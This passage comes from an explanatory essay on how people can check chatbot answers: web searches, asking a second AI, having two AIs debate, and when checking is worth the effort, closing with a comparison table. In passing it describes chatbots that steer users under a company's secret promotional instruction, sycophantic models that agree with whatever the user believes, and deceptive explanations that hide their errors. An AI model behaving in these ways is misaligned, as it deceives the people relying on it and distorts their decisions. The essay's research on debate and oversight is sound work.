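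Searching also increased belief in true stories from low-quality sources and, less consistently, in true stories from mainstream sources. It therefore seems to have made people more likely to judge unfamiliar stories true, whether or not they were, which is roughly the opposite of a general warning's effect.

The wording of a search probably matters a good deal. Someone who searches for "vaccine freeze-drying emissions" is using the misleading explanation's own topic and vocabulary, and will find pages confirming that freeze-drying uses energy. Searching for "largest sources of greenhouse gas emissions" will instead bring up a ranking that refutes the claim. A search like this might take two or three minutes, based on the checking times in Si and colleagues' experiment. But search engines now often put an AI-written summary above the results, so a reader who leaves a chatbot to check its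 answer may end up reading another language model's output.

### Asking a second AI

A second chatbot can answer the same question in seconds, but its agreement is weaker evidence that the first answer is correct if the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose two models each get 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions right. If their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on 1% of the questions and both right on 81%, so about 1.2% of the answers they agree on will be wrong. Now suppose that whenever one is wrong, the other has a 50% chance of being wrong too. They will both be wrong on 5% of the questions and both right on 85%, so about 5.6% of their shared answers will be wrong. Agreement between the models then cuts the risk of error by less than half, compared with almost nine-tenths when their errors are independent.

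Real models do share errors. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies.

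A second chatbot's opinion should be more useful against steering than against misconceptions. Models can share a misconception because they learned from similar text, but one company's secret instruction to promote a hotel doesn't affect a competitor's chatbot. If the two chatbots disagree, one may be steering, though the disagreement doesn't show which. This check doesn't work if the same hotel pays both companies.

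The user should ask the second AI the original question without mentioning the first AI's answer. Pasting in the explanation gives the second AI an argument to follow, and a sycophantic model may agree with whatever the user seems to believe. In Costello and colleagues' corrective conversations, the second AI saw the full transcript, but it had instructions to rebut it. Sharing a transcript also raises a privacy concern. In a survey that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, 82% of users considered their chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive.

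### Hearing two AIs argue

A person can have two AIs argue for opposite answers and then decide which one is right. Researchers developed this method, called debate, to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The researchers hope each side will expose the other's errors.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had people answer questions about stories they could not read. Two AIs that had read the story argued for different answers. People chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had only the question and the possible answers. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine, so people had some evidence that didn't depend on trusting either side.

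*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without a hidden text or verified quotations. The experiments had 507 participants in total and covered little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants started with the wrong general belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a specific claim, each taking three turns of up to 100 words.

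Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When people instead questioned a single AI that argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps and a single adviser doesn't. The rise after debate was statistically significant, but judging by the percentages, the debate group had only about 92 people and the other group about 80. The debate group also started 10 points lower, and the 9-point gap between the groups' final scores could be due to chance.

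People who heard both sides still chose the wrong one of two answers 42% of the time. Verified quotations may explain much of the difference from Khan and colleagues' result. The tasks also differ in other ways. A question about a story has an answer in the text, and readers seldom have strong feelings about it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people judging AI debates on controversial factual claims were right 70.1% of the time.

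People's confidence after a debate also helped predict whether their answers were right. In pooled data from two debate experiments by Carro and colleagues, 61% of all final answers were right, compared with 74% of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. But confidence can be a poor guide after one-sided conversations. In the DISARM experiment, it rose equally whether or not the AI had swayed people.

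A debate of this length takes two or three minutes to read and can fail in several ways. If both AIs share a false assumption, neither will challenge it. The order of speaking can matter too. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, judges favoured whichever AI spoke second, although those judges were AIs playing human characters. A debate also assumes that one of the two answers is right, so someone who has two AIs argue over which of two supplements to buy may never hear that neither works.

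Letting a third AI pick the winner of a debate would save time, but Carro and colleagues found mixed results. When the models were given no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though chance could explain the drop.

Panels of AI judges that discussed the debates did better when they contained different models. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority with the right answer gave it up 16.5% of the time, while those in the minority with the wrong answer switched to the right one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The researchers had told the judges beforehand what to believe, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere, but the difference is still a good reason not to consult several copies of the same chatbot.

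### When people bother to check

All of these routines take effort, and people can accept the answer without checking it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits and against the effort of doing the task themselves. On this view, people check an explanation when checking is much easier than working out the answer.

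Five studies tested the idea with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw its proposed route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

The highlighted route reduced how often people accepted wrong suggestions in the largest mazes, which were hard to solve alone, but had no clear effect in small and medium mazes. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were no better than no explanation, presumably because they took a lot of effort to follow. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, although only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one.

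A chatbot's explanation is usually more like the written directions, because it takes effort to follow and no color marks where the reasoning goes wrong. A deceptive explanation also hides its errors, whereas the simulated AI revealed its own. The finding that explanations can help therefore applies to explanations that make mistakes easy to see.

A rough calculation shows when checking is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that an explanation is misleading, *h* the chance that a check reveals it, *L* the cost of being misled and *t* the cost of checking. Ignoring false alarms, checking pays if

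*p* × *h* × *L* > *t*.

Suppose that 2% of explanations are misleading, and that a check takes two and a half minutes and catches half of them. Checking is then worthwhile only if being misled would do harm equivalent to losing more than about four hours. Spending an hour and a half checking every claim in a long conversation would be worthwhile only if the harm were equivalent to losing around four working weeks. On these figures, it is reasonable to skip the check when asking which film to watch, but not when choosing a mortgage.

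### What each routine can catch

The table combines these results with the earlier ones on explaining back and recording beliefs. The times are rough estimates for a single claim or a short explanation.

| Routine | Time | The claim is false | The reasoning fails | The speaker is steering | One's own belief has moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write down an answer and a rating first, and rate again afterwards | 1 minute | Only if the first answer was right and the person sticks to it | No | No | Yes, roughly |
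| Consider the opposite | 1–2 minutes | Sometimes, with relevant knowledge | Often, if the gap is visible in the text | Sometimes, by exposing unequal treatment of the options | No |
| Look for manipulative tactics | 1 minute | No | Rarely | Only if it is blatant | No |
| Explain how the reasons lead to the conclusion | A few minutes | No, if the false account is consistent | Often | No | No |
| Read laterally about the source | A few minutes | Sometimes | No | Sometimes, if the source's interests are public | No |
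| Search the web for the claim | 2–3 minutes | Yes, if reliable sites cover it | Sometimes, if the search isn't worded like the explanation | No | No |
| Put the same question to a different company's AI | 1 minute | Often, unless the models share the error | Rarely | Sometimes, if the answers differ | No |
| Have two AIs argue opposite sides | 2–3 minutes | Somewhat better than chance, and more often with verified quotations | Sometimes, if the opponent points it out | No | No |
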